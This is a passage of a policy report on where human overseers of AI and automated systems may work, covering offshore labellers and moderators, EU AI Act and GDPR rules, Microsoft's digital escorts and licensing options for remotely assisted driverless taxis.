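It is harder to show that such differences survive in the finished model. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to rate chatbot conversations, and found that the chatbots' ranking could depend on whose ratings they counted. A model trained on one group's ratings would probably reflect that group's preferences. However, developers mix labels from many places, write detailed instructions to reduce disagreement and rarely disclose who did the labelling.

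One popular example is the word "delve", which ChatGPT used remarkably often. The journalist Alex Hern suggested in 2024 that the habit came from African labellers, because the word is more common in business English in Nigeria than in Britain or America. The guess is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI has the records to check it.

Instructions and pay also affect labellers' accuracy. Johann Laux, Fabian Stephany and Alice Liefgreen gave 307 labellers the same task with different instructions and pay. Those with clear rules were 14% more accurate than those with vague standards. A bonus improved accuracy further, to 87.5% among labellers who also had clear rules, the highest of any group. A developer in any country can write clear rules and pay bonuses, so this experiment gives more reason to regulate instructions and pay than to regulate where labellers work.

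Laux and colleagues did not study trauma or exhaustion. Someone with the chronic insomnia that Lemma described would probably judge violent videos less well at the end of a night shift than at the start of a day shift. But the Kenyan lawsuits are about harm to the moderators, so the judges have had no reason to examine how often the moderators made mistakes.

Poor pay may also encourage labellers to automate their work. In a 2023 experiment on Amazon's crowdwork platform, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that between 33% and 46% of workers had used a language model to write summaries they were supposed to write themselves. Only 44 people took part, and the task was unusually easy to automate. If many labellers do this, a developer that pays for human judgment may get another model's output instead.

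### The Ethiopian lawsuit

Failures in moderation can also harm members of the public. In October 2021 Facebook users in Ethiopia began to accuse Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor from the Tigrayan minority, of links with a rebel group. Three weeks later, gunmen followed him home and killed him. His son, Abrham Meareg, sued Meta in Nairobi in December 2022, together with another Ethiopian and a Kenyan rights organisation. They say Meta's algorithms spread the hatred and the company employed too few moderators who understood local languages.

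Meta argued that it was not registered in Kenya and that Facebook's terms of service sent such disputes to American courts. The High Court rejected this argument in April 2025. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, explains that the judge relied on the moderation centre in Nairobi, which was operating when the claimants filed their petition. Sama stopped the work three months after the filing.

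The moderators' location therefore gave the victims a court to sue in, even though the killing happened in another country and Meta is based in a third. In the taxi case, the equivalent would be a pedestrian injured in A suing the company in B because its overseers worked there. The precedent is useful for victims, but a company can weaken it by closing the centre. The High Court was due to hear arguments about new evidence on 12 November 2026, so this case has not reached trial either.

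### What the Digital Services Act requires

European users have more specific rights under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. If a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must give reasons and say whether it used automation. The user has at least six months to complain, free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Small companies are mostly exempt.

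Under article 20, the platform must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. This is weaker than a right to have a person review every complaint. A platform could let software propose thousands of decisions and have staff supervise the process, and it would be hard for a user to find out how closely anyone had looked. (The EU's AI Act has separate rules on human oversight, for high-risk systems.)

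A dissatisfied user can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, but its decision does not bind the platform. The platform's complaints system must also be usable. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram broke the rules because users could not explain their appeals or attach evidence. Without that information, even a careful moderator in Dublin would struggle to correct a mistake.

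Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also report how many people moderate content in each official EU language, what qualifications they have and how accurate the platform's automated systems are in each language. In its first report, in late 2023, X listed 2,294 moderators working in English but only 81 in German, 52 in French and two in Italian. In May 2024 the Commission said that X had since cut its number of moderators by almost 20% and reduced its coverage from 11 EU languages to seven.

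These numbers are old, but they show why counting moderators by language is useful. A moderator who speaks no Italian cannot reliably judge whether an Italian post is a threat or a joke, however good their working conditions are. The requirement covers only the EU's official languages, so it would not have revealed how many moderators understood Amharic or Tigrinya during the war in Ethiopia.

Platforms do not have to report which country their moderators work in, who employs them or how long they spend on each decision, so a moderator in Nairobi who speaks fluent French counts the same as one in Paris. For a user in Lyon, that is mostly reasonable, because language and training affect the decision more than distance does. If the decision is wrong, the Commission can fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover without finding the moderator or asking Kenya for help.

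## Do general AI and data laws say where the human overseer must be?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor its Digital Services Act requires a human overseer to be in the EU, though the AI Act is more specific about what the overseer must be able to do. An employer in Frankfurt could use software to rank job applicants and have people in Manila check the rankings, as long as they were competent and could overrule the software. Data protection law could make this harder, because letting an outside contractor in Manila view an application may count as exporting personal data. The Pentagon, by contrast, restricted who could work on its cloud systems. For nearly a decade, Microsoft dealt with the restriction by having Americans paste in commands from engineers in China, often without understanding the commands.

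### Which companies the AI Act covers

The AI Act puts its duties on organisations, not on individual overseers. A provider develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, and a deployer uses a system under its own authority. Under *Article 2* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Act covers deployers in the EU, as well as providers and deployers elsewhere if someone uses the system's output in the EU.

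In the Frankfurt example, the Act would treat the ranking software as high-risk because it affects people's access to work. If the employer runs the software and pays a contractor in Manila to check the rankings, the employer is the deployer. If the contractor runs the software itself and sends back only the scores, the contractor is probably a deployer too, and the Act applies because the employer uses the scores in Germany. The Act's *Recital 22* describes a similar arrangement and explains that the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding the Act by contracting the work out.

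The recital is slightly narrower than the article because it refers to output "intended to be used in the Union". Suppose the contractor scored an applicant for a Philippine client, which later passed the score to a German company without telling the contractor. Article 2 would seem to cover the contractor, but the recital suggests otherwise. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, so the contractor would be taking a risk by relying on the recital's narrower wording.

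The Act therefore applies well beyond the EU, though enforcing it against a deployer with no presence there would be difficult. Foreign providers of high-risk systems must appoint a representative in the EU, but foreign deployers have no such duty. If the contractor in Manila ignored a letter from a German regulator, the regulator would probably turn to the employer in Frankfurt.

The driverless taxi in the hypothetical case would be largely outside these rules, even if country A were Germany, because the Act leaves cars, aircraft, trains and marine equipment mainly to their own safety laws. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, those laws will eventually include requirements matching articles 8 to 15 of the Act. These articles require that people be able to oversee a system, but the deployer's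 duty to choose competent overseers is in article 26. EU vehicle law could therefore require a taxi that people can oversee and leave the choice of overseers to national law or the company.

### What articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 is mainly about design. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, lists what a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

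- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that people tend to trust automated output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene, or stop the system safely

Someone in Manila could do all of this for job applications. Distance might matter for a system that has to stop quickly, but the article sets no limit on latency. Its strictest staffing rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. They could work in the same office or on different continents.

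The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It does not mention their location, nationality or employer. It also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has specified. This is strong evidence that the Act allows offshore oversight.

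A provider could still restrict where the overseer must be, because deployers must follow the instructions that come with a high-risk system, and those instructions can include oversight measures. If the provider of a hospital monitoring system specified that a nurse on the ward must be able to stop it, a hospital could not lawfully move that job to a call centre abroad. This restriction would come from a private company and apply only to that product.

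Giving a contractor's staff authority may be harder than training them. A reviewer in Manila might have a button that reverses a ranking but need a manager's approval to press it, or lose a bonus for working too slowly. The Facebook moderator in Nairobi who said she had about a minute for each item could remove posts, so she had authority in a narrow sense. Whether an overseer under that kind of pressure has the "necessary support" is debatable, and no court has yet interpreted the phrase.

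These duties do not apply yet, so courts will have to wait to rule on them. The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as employment, education and credit assessment, but the National Law Review reported that the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

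Even then, if a system was already on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties will apply only after a significant change to its design. The Frankfurt employer could buy such a system in November 2027 and use it for years without having to meet article 26. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

### How a regulator could check competence in Manila

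National authorities will supervise most deployers. The European Commission's AI Office supervises a smaller set of systems, including those that a company has built on its own general-purpose model and AI within the largest online platforms. It supervises a deployer of these systems only if the deployer is the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group.

Under the AI Office's new powers, its officials may enter business premises "located in the Union", copy records and ask staff for explanations. They may also inspect remotely and order a company to preserve data. If a company does not cooperate, they can impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. As the *Lotus* rule would suggest, they have no power to enter an office in Manila, though they could question a reviewer there by video if the reviewer agreed.

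The German authority would have to start with the Frankfurt employer. Deployers must cooperate with regulators and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The authority could ask for the reviewers' training records and test results, and for the contract that sets out when they may overrule the software. It could also compare the logs with the reviewers' workload. If a team had approved 50,000 rankings without changing one, the authority would have good reason to doubt that anyone was checking them, wherever the team was based.

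The logs may be incomplete, because deployers have to keep only those under their control. If the contractor runs the software, the records may be on its servers in the Philippines. Logs also record what a reviewer clicked but not what the reviewer understood. A regulator would need to interview the reviewer or test them on cases with known errors to find that out.

It would also need a standard to judge the results against. The Act does not define competence for article 26, and AI overseers have no general licence like the one remote pilots hold. The Omnibus requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the article, and these could specify what evidence a deployer should keep.

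The same law weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. That duty covers staff and others who operate AI on a company's behalf, so it would include the reviewers in Manila. A company now only has to support their learning and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A short online course might be enough. Article 26 is stricter because it requires the overseers of a high-risk system to have the necessary competence.

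### When looking at a screen counts as a data transfer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It does not define a transfer. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, filled the gap with a three-part test in the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021* (2023):

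- The GDPR covers the organisation that provides the data, for the activity in question.
- That organisation sends the data to a separate organisation or makes the data available to it.
- The receiving organisation is outside the European Economic Area, whether or not the GDPR also covers it.

If a contractor in Manila displays the Frankfurt employer's applications on a screen, that counts as a transfer, even if the data stays on a server in Germany.

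Whether viewing data from abroad counts as a transfer depends on whom the viewer works for, even if the data on the screen is the same. In one of the EDPB's examples, an employee of a Polish company travels abroad on business and opens the company's database on his laptop. This is not a transfer, because no separate organisation receives the data. In another example, a transfer does take place, because an outside company in a non-EU country views European clients' data to provide technical support.

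The National Law Review applies the reasoning about George to an employee who works remotely from a non-EU country. That seems right, since an employee who stays abroad longer is still not a separate organisation.

| Who views the applications in Manila | Is it a transfer? | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Its own employee | Probably not | Assess the risks of access from the Philippines |
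| Staff of its Philippine subsidiary | Usually | Use an approved legal basis for the transfer |
| An outside contractor's staff | Yes | Use an approved legal basis for the transfer |

A transfer is easiest when the Commission has decided that the other country protects personal data adequately. Otherwise the two organisations usually sign standard clauses that the Commission has approved. The exporter must also consider whether local law, such as a government's power to demand data, would prevent the recipient from keeping the promises in the contract. If the exporter cannot ensure essentially equivalent protection, it has to stop the transfer, which would rule out a contractor in that country.

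In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China had remote access to European users' data and the company had not shown that the data's protection there was equivalent to the EU's. TikTok said it would appeal.

A company that employs people directly avoids the transfer rules, but the underlying risk remains. The company must still keep the data secure, and the EDPB notes that the company may conclude that some work would be unlawful in a particular country even without a transfer. For example, it might have to forbid staff from taking their laptops there.

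The rules can also apply when both organisations are outside Europe. Suppose Waymo ran taxis in Germany and showed their camera images to a vendor's staff in the Philippines. In a similar example, the EDPB says a transfer occurs when an online shop outside Europe that targets European customers passes their details to a contractor outside Europe, so Waymo would probably need safeguards in its contract with the vendor. Blurring faces could reduce the privacy risk, but the vendor's staff might then be unable to tell whether a pedestrian had noticed the car.

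None of this tests whether the overseer is competent. A contractor could agree to every required clause and still employ people who miss obvious errors. At most, the rules might encourage a company to hire overseers directly, which would leave one fewer firm that could be responsible when something goes wrong.

### The American rule on bulk data

A US Justice Department national security rule, which took effect in April 2025, restricts deals that would give certain countries, or people and companies linked to them, access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. The countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The thresholds include the precise locations of more than 1,000 devices and the health or financial records of more than 10,000 people.

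Selling such data to a buyer in China is generally illegal. A company can legally hire an employee or contractor there if it follows federal security requirements, which are designed to stop that person from seeing identifiable data in a usable form. A software engineer might be able to work on encrypted files, but an overseer who has to look at patients' records or follow vehicles on a map could hardly do the job. The rule therefore comes close to banning companies from hiring people in China for that kind of oversight.

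The American rule covers employment as well as services, so unlike the European test, it treats George and the outside contractor alike. Coverage depends more on residence and ownership than on citizenship. A Chinese citizen living in Manila is not automatically covered, but a Philippine contractor would be if a Chinese company owned half of it. The Philippines is not on the list, so the rule doesn't generally prevent Waymo from using assistants there.

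### Microsoft's digital escorts

The Pentagon's restriction was stricter, requiring anyone who handled its sensitive cloud data to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident. This was a problem for Microsoft because engineers around the world maintained its cloud. Indy Crowley, who negotiated with the government for Microsoft, told the American investigative news organisation ProPublica that defence officials had raised the idea of hiring Americans to do the maintenance. He said the labour costs would have made the service prohibitively expensive.

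Microsoft instead introduced "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who supervised the foreign engineers. ProPublica revealed the practice in July 2025. An engineer in China filed a request, and an escort in the United States picked it up. On a video call, the engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall, and sent the commands. The escort pasted them into the Pentagon's system. Some of the data there directly supported military operations, although none of it was classified.

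One contractor, Insight Global, had a team of about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of these exchanges a month with Microsoft's staff in China. It advertised the job from $18 an hour. The main requirement was a security clearance, while specific technical skills were only "highly preferred" or "nice to have". (Insight Global said that it assessed candidates' technical ability and trained them.)

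Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, described the escorts as "somewhat technically proficient" and said they were mainly there to stop engineers from seeing passwords or customer data. Escorts could end and report a suspicious session, and their presence meant there was a witness and a recording.

Many of the escorts could not work out what a command would do before they ran it. Erickson said that if an engineer sent a harmful program with a harmless name like "fix_servers.sh", the escorts "would have no idea". An escort still in the job told ProPublica that they had to trust the engineers because "we really can't tell".

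Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' systems or data, that escorts received specific training, and that it reviewed requests for safety through an internal process. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped to develop the scheme, said that audit logs and other controls left minimal risk. These defences are partly convincing, because an escort need not be the only safeguard, but reviewing logs may reveal an attack only after it has happened. The anonymous escort was sure that someone would catch a malicious update, but not that they would do so before it caused damage.

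The failure was that the people assigned to check the supervised engineers' work often lacked the knowledge to do so. ProPublica did not establish that any of the engineers had attacked the government.

Microsoft considered the arrangement compliant with the Pentagon's rule because only an American entered commands in the system. ProPublica called it a work-around, and the rule was arguably meant to keep foreigners from influencing the system at all. The escorts had the required status and were in the United States, but this did not enable them to understand the commands. Older federal guidance on maintenance work in restricted offices had required escorts to be "technically qualified" as well as cleared. In Microsoft's similar scheme, clearance seems to have mattered much more than technical qualification.

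In the AI Act's terms, Microsoft's escorts had something like the power to stop described in article 14, but often lacked the competence that article 26 requires. (The comparison is loose, because the escorts supervised people rather than AI systems, and the Act excludes purely military systems.) Like the escorts, the assistant in Michigan who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus was in the right country. That may have been a simple mistake by a qualified person, whereas Microsoft routinely asked the escorts to approve work they could not evaluate.

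Location still mattered in this case, because the main security worry was that the engineers were in China. The Yale researcher Jeremy Daum told ProPublica that a citizen or company there would struggle to resist a direct request from the security forces. An unqualified escort supervising an engineer in Canada would be a smaller risk. This is a reason to restrict where the engineers work, but the escort's location does little to reduce the danger if the escort cannot recognise a harmful command.

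### What the Pentagon changed

Within days of the report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the Pentagon's cloud. ProPublica then reported that the company had also used its Chinese workforce to service other parts of the US government. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that engineers from any foreign country should "NEVER" maintain or access the department's systems, according to ProPublica.

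ProPublica reported that in August the Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter documenting a "breach of trust" and began investigating whether any of the engineers had compromised national security. Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts. But a security plan it had submitted to the Pentagon, which ProPublica obtained, did not mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China.

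The requirements that followed in September 2025 are less absolute than Hegseth's statement, since they still let foreign staff from "non-adversarial countries" do the work under escort. According to ProPublica, escorts must now be "technically qualified in the code/system or technology" to which they are giving access. The company must also keep detailed logs of the escort's and engineer's identities, their countries of origin, the commands they ran and the settings they changed. That December, Congress used the annual defence law to ban access from China and other adversary countries.

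The rule on qualifications addresses the escorts' weakness more directly than the ban on China does. Under the ban alone, an escort could still paste in a command from an engineer in Toronto without understanding it, and a criminal who had taken over that engineer's account could exploit this. The qualification rule will probably also be more expensive to follow, because someone who can read an engineer's code well enough to spot a hidden attack could often do the engineer's job and is unlikely to work as an escort for $18 an hour.

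## What could replace a rule about where the overseer sits?

A country could let overseers work abroad and regulate the company that uses them. It could license the company, require it to keep people nearby who can stop its vehicles, and withdraw the licence if the foreign control centre refuses an inspection. For remote assistants, these measures would probably do more for safety than a location rule. They would not help the police breath-test a remote driver in another country. That would require an agreement with the other country, and UN work on remote driving has not yet produced one.

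In the hypothetical case, a taxi in country A injures a pedestrian after following bad advice from a contractor's employee in country B. The taxi company is in country C. In the table, A adopts one design at a time, has no location rule and makes the company insure its cars.

| | Licensed company with assets in A | Representative or responders in A | Logs and inspection as a permit condition | Treaty between A and B |
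|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the pedestrian? | The insurer, or the licensee from its local assets | The insurer; the representative only if A's law makes it liable | The insurer | The insurer; the treaty could also make judgments enforceable in B |
| Whom can A punish? | The licensee | The representative, for its own failures | The permit holder, for withholding records or access | The overseer and contractor too, with B's help |
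| Who can inspect the centre? | B's authorities; A only by consent | B's authorities; A only by consent | A's inspectors, if B and the contractor let them in | B's officials, on A's behalf |
| Who can stop the taxis? | A's regulator, by suspending the licence | Responders, directly | A's regulator, by suspending the permit | B's police can close the centre, but A still needs its own way to stop the cars |
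| What if the company is insolvent? | The insurance and any deposit remain | Responders may leave unless somebody has paid them in advance | Logs may disappear unless someone else holds a copy | B can still question the overseer |
| What if B refuses to help? | A can still act against the licensee | Responders can still stop the cars | A can suspend the permit | A can stop accepting overseers in B |

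### A licence for the company

The Law Commission recommended that every remotely driven vehicle have a licensed organisation responsible for it. An applicant would have to show that it was reputable, financially sound and competent, partly by naming the people in charge of safety and explaining why they were qualified. It would also submit a safety case. The regulator would then set licence conditions, for example on working hours, workstations and what the vehicle does when the connection fails. Licences would initially last five years.

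If the company broke a condition, the regulator could order it to comply, fine it, make it provide redress, or suspend the licence. Misrepresenting safety information in the safety case would be a crime. These sanctions are much stronger than any that ministers could introduce without a new act of Parliament. Under the interim scheme that the Commission also proposed, the maximum fine for a car would be £1,000.

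In the hypothetical case, A's regulator would ask whether the licensee had met its licence conditions, and would not have to work out whether the overseer, the contractor or the software caused the injury. The result could depend on how the regulator had worded those conditions. The Commission suggested that licensees should take "reasonable care" that their connection is suitable. Transport for London and Transport for West Midlands thought this was too weak, while developers wanted the same standard for other duties, such as maintenance. If the licensee only had to take reasonable care over its overseers, it could argue that it had chosen a reputable contractor in B and checked the training. Under a strict duty, it would be responsible for the contractor's mistake anyway. A strict duty makes more sense for offshore work, because the licensee can check its contractor more easily than A's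 regulator can.

California has shown how much power a regulator gains by issuing permits. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, Waymo's former rival, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country, and its owner, General Motors, abandoned the robotaxi business the following year. The suspension would have been just as effective if all of Cruise's remote assistants had been in Manila. But the regulator depended on the company for evidence, and Cruise later admitted filing a false report about the crash with federal officials.

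Local assets are also easy to remove. A taxi company could have plenty of money in A when it applied for a licence, then lease its cars and send each day's takings to C. The Commission would let ministers define what counts as appropriate financial standing. A deposit or bank guarantee would be safer than a balance sheet because the money would still be available if the company collapsed.

The Commission intended the licence to accompany a ban on driving from abroad, not to replace it. It thought British officials would struggle to check whether a foreign centre had enough staff, gave them proper breaks and was safe to work in. Without the ban, the regulator would have strong powers over the company but would depend on it for information about the centre.

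### A local representative or local responders

Some developers told the Commission that moving every part of their operation to Britain would be disproportionate. Einride, a Swedish company that develops driverless lorries, suggested letting a foreign company appoint a "designated agent" there instead. An agent gives the courts somewhere to deliver papers, which can save a claimant a lot of time. Daniel Motaung, the moderator who sued Meta in Kenya, waited 20 months after starting the case to get permission to deliver his papers abroad.

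However, an agent may have little money and no control over the cars. Unless A's law made the agent liable for injuries, the agent would do little more than forward documents to the company. If the law did impose that liability, agents would demand a deposit or a guarantee from the company and would in effect become a second insurer.

Responders who can reach the car are more useful. Waymo already has both overseas assistants and a response team in the United States, and California will require companies to send technicians to stranded cars. In the hypothetical case, responders would arrive too late to correct the advice, but they could keep the car from moving again, help the police and preserve the car's data.

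The strongest version of this design adds a duty manager in A who can halt the whole fleet. If B's government closed the centre or a cable failed, the manager could still bring every taxi to a minimal risk condition (a stable, stopped state), but only if the manager's controls do not run through the centre in B. The manager also needs to know when to use them. Microsoft's escorts had the authority to end a session but often could not tell when they should. However, deciding to stop a fleet after a serious crash requires less expertise than judging an engineer's code.

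If the company became insolvent, its overseers in B and its responders in A might stop work on the same day. Hundreds of taxis could then be stuck in traffic with nobody to move them. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the company to pay a towing firm in advance.

### Inspecting a centre in another country

A's inspectors have no right to enter an office in B, but A can refuse to let the company operate if the office turns them away. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly inspects foreign factories that supply the United States. If a factory refuses inspection, American law treats its drugs as adulterated, and the FDA can stop them at the border. Taxis do not cross a border each day, so A would rely on the permit the company needs to keep them on the road.

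Foreign inspections tend to be weaker than domestic ones. The US Government Accountability Office found that the FDA often gave foreign factories up to 12 weeks' notice, whereas most of its inspections in the US were unannounced. A foreign control centre given that much notice could put extra staff on shift for the visit. In May 2025 the FDA said it would make more unannounced inspections abroad.

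B's government may refuse an inspection even if the contractor agrees to one. For more than a decade, China prevented American inspectors from fully examining Chinese firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban trading in those companies' shares after three years without inspections, which put well over 100 companies at risk of losing their American listings. The two countries signed an agreement in August 2022, and in December the American audit regulator said it had complete access for the first time. B would have much less reason to give way over one contractor with a few dozen employees.

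Inspection is most useful before anything goes wrong. A's officials could watch a shift, time the breaks and test overseers on recorded scenes with known answers. After the injury, the logs matter more. They should show who handled the request, what images the overseer saw, what the overseer answered and what the car did next. Some respondents suggested further duties for licensees, and the Commission thought these might have to include recording who was driving at any given time.

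The permit should make failure to produce these logs a breach in itself. The company could not then benefit from its contractor's silence or from B's refusal to cooperate. The servers might be switched off in an insolvency, so an independent firm should hold a copy of the logs. This design still compensates nobody.

### A treaty with the country where the overseers work

Only the treaty would let A reach the overseer personally. The Commission's exception for countries that help to enforce British rules would depend on such an agreement. It did not draft one, but the earlier problems with breath tests, evidence and extradition suggest what A and B would need:

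- B's police would test and question overseers at A's request, within an hour or two and not after months of correspondence.
- B would seize and send the centre's records under a fast procedure.
- Each country would recognise the other's licences and enforce its driving bans.
- B would either surrender a suspect or prosecute the suspect itself.

Some of this already exists between close neighbours. Britain and Ireland have recognised each other's driving bans since 2017, so a London court can affect a driver's licence in Dublin.

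In the hypothetical case, the police in B could visit the centre on the day of the injury, test the overseer for alcohol and copy the workstation's records. But the overseer only advised the car. If A's law has no suitable offence for careless advice, A could not seek the overseer's extradition. A would have to create such an offence, and B would probably need an equivalent.

A would also depend on B's goodwill every time it used the treaty. B's police might give a foreign traffic case the lowest priority, especially if the control centres were important employers. A could respond by removing B from its list of approved countries, but this threat is credible only if the company can move the work quickly. The Commission saw a similar problem inside the United Kingdom, where British officials might be unable to inspect a centre in Northern Ireland unless matching legislation applied there.

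### Progress at the United Nations

Two UN forums in Geneva deal with automated vehicles. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations writes technical rules for the vehicles, while the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety is responsible for the traffic conventions. The vehicle forum has made much more progress.

On 24 June 2026 it approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. Manufacturers will have to maintain an audited safety management system, monitor how their vehicles perform on the road, and record safety data. The rules consist of a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals, and a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and Canada, which approve vehicles differently.

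The UN Regulation cannot take effect before late January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the agreement's members object.

Japan's representative told the forum in March that the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management and safety case than on pass-or-fail tests. That approach could suit control centres, because an auditor can examine staffing and training, which a track test cannot measure. But the auditor may not come from the country where the cars drive. *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, records that Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements on the competence of approval authorities would also apply to countries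 receiving an approved vehicle. Britain replied that they would apply only to the authority granting approval. Country A could therefore have to accept another country's approval of a taxi without having its own experts to assess it, although it could still refuse the company an operating permit.

The texts contain little about overseers. The original versions do not address remote assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In April, the University of Warwick's engineering group WMG pointed out that the draft regulation referred to "remote" functions 19 times but defined only remote termination. WMG asked the UN to define remote monitoring, assistance and intervention and to say which of these the regulation covers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

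This gap matters because manufacturers may rely on remote staff to meet the requirements. Britain proposed guidance that would let a manufacturer use remote intervention when police tell a car to pull over or move. The guidance is still a draft, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that countries expect to vote on it in March 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an ergonomics expert warned a working party of the same forum in 2021 not to assume that remote handling would be a viable backup when an automated system gets into difficulty. A follow-on group is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026. Its agenda includes safety cases and monitoring, according to a GlobalAutoRegs summary.

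Progress on traffic law has been slower. The road safety forum resumed work in September 2022 on a resolution that would define "remote driver", according to *United Nations Automated Vehicles group adopts new road traffic rules* by CLEPA, the European car suppliers' association. The resolution would only be a recommendation. A separate expert group is drafting a new legal instrument on automated vehicles in traffic, and the United Nations' *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025) lists a session on 9 December 2025.

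The main treaty change so far is an amendment to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic that took effect in July 2022. It lets an automated system satisfy the rule that every vehicle must have a driver if the system complies with national law, but only in the territory where that law applies. It does not oblige B to test, question or surrender anybody for A.

### What trade agreements allow

A centre in Tijuana that drove cars in California would be exporting a service, so a location rule can conflict with trade agreements. The local presence clause in the services chapter of the US-Mexico-Canada agreement bars a member from requiring another member's service supplier to open an office or "be resident" in its territory before supplying a service across the border. Article 10.6 of the CPTPP, a mainly Pacific trade pact that Britain joined in December 2024, contains almost the same rule.

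These clauses apply more clearly to some of the alternatives than to a location rule. They prohibit A from making a foreign company set up a subsidiary or a representative office, though requiring it to name an independent agent for court papers is arguably different. California's law regulates where the driver sits, and the driver is normally the supplier's employee, not the supplier. A Mexican company could answer that it cannot put drivers in the United States without opening a workplace there. That is a good argument, but a trade tribunal might not accept it.

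Each country can list rules and sectors that the clauses do not cover, and these lists often include parts of road transport. The United States, for example, kept a right to limit Mexican long-haul lorry services beyond the border zone in some circumstances. It also protected state laws that existed when the agreement took effect in 2020, but that protection does not cover a law that California passed in 2026.

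Neither agreement protects Waymo's vendors in the Philippines, because the country has not joined either one. They would have to rely on the services agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which requires a country to open only the markets it has listed. It is unclear whether remote assistance would count as transport, a computer service or something else, and the classification could determine whether a country has promised to open its market to it.

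If a country has made a full commitment, a ban on supply from abroad can break it. Antigua won a WTO case on this point in 2005, after the United States prohibited online gambling from other countries. The appeal judges treated the ban as a quota of zero. The United States argued that it needed the ban to protect public morals, and the judges partly agreed. But the United States had not shown that it applied the ban even-handedly, because a federal law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races.

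Similar exceptions cover measures necessary to protect human life or to enforce other laws. A government defending a location rule would have to explain why someone may drive a car in Los Angeles from Texas but not from Tijuana. The reach of the police would be a better explanation than latency. The other side could then point to licences, responders and inspections as less restrictive ways to achieve the same safety. The better these alternatives work, the harder it is to argue that a location rule is necessary.

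The Law Commission's proposal would be easier to defend than California's rule because it admits countries that agree to help with enforcement. WTO law allows such recognition agreements if other countries get a fair chance to negotiate their own.

The two regional agreements have broader security exceptions than the WTO. Both agreements let a government take measures it "considers necessary" for its essential security, which leaves a tribunal little to review. The WTO exception mainly covers military supplies, nuclear material and emergencies in international relations, so it would be hard to use against a friendly country in normal times.

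Trade law also affects how inspections should be designed. Both regional agreements restrict rules that force companies to keep their computers in a particular country, although the CPTPP allows exceptions for legitimate public policy. A permit that required the company to keep its logs on a server in A might breach these agreements. A safer permit would require the company to produce the logs in A within a few hours, wherever it keeps them. The Commission similarly wanted licensees to make their records "available in Great Britain".

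A company that dislikes a location rule cannot enforce any of this itself. It has to persuade its government to bring a case, which can take years. Antigua won the right to retaliate against $21 million of American trade a year, but the United States did not lift its ban.

### The case for keeping location rules

The alternatives work by threatening the company, and regulators may hesitate to carry out the threat. Once thousands of people rely on a taxi service, suspending it hurts passengers and local staff as well as the company. A regulator might tolerate poor records from a centre in B for years before suspending the service. If the centre is in A, ordinary inspectors and police can deal with one bad shift manager or one drunk driver without stopping the fleet.

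A location rule also protects A from events in B. B's government could close the centre in a diplomatic dispute, or a typhoon could cut its power. If the company had put all its overseers there, every taxi would lose human help at once. A backup centre in A would reduce this risk, but keeping enough trained staff there to take over immediately would cancel much of the saving from going abroad.

Small regulators also have practical reasons to prefer location rules. Officials who have never audited a safety management system can still visit an office across town, whereas sending experts to several countries every year is expensive. It is also easier to relax a location rule later than to introduce one after the company has spent money abroad and may have trade lawyers ready to object.

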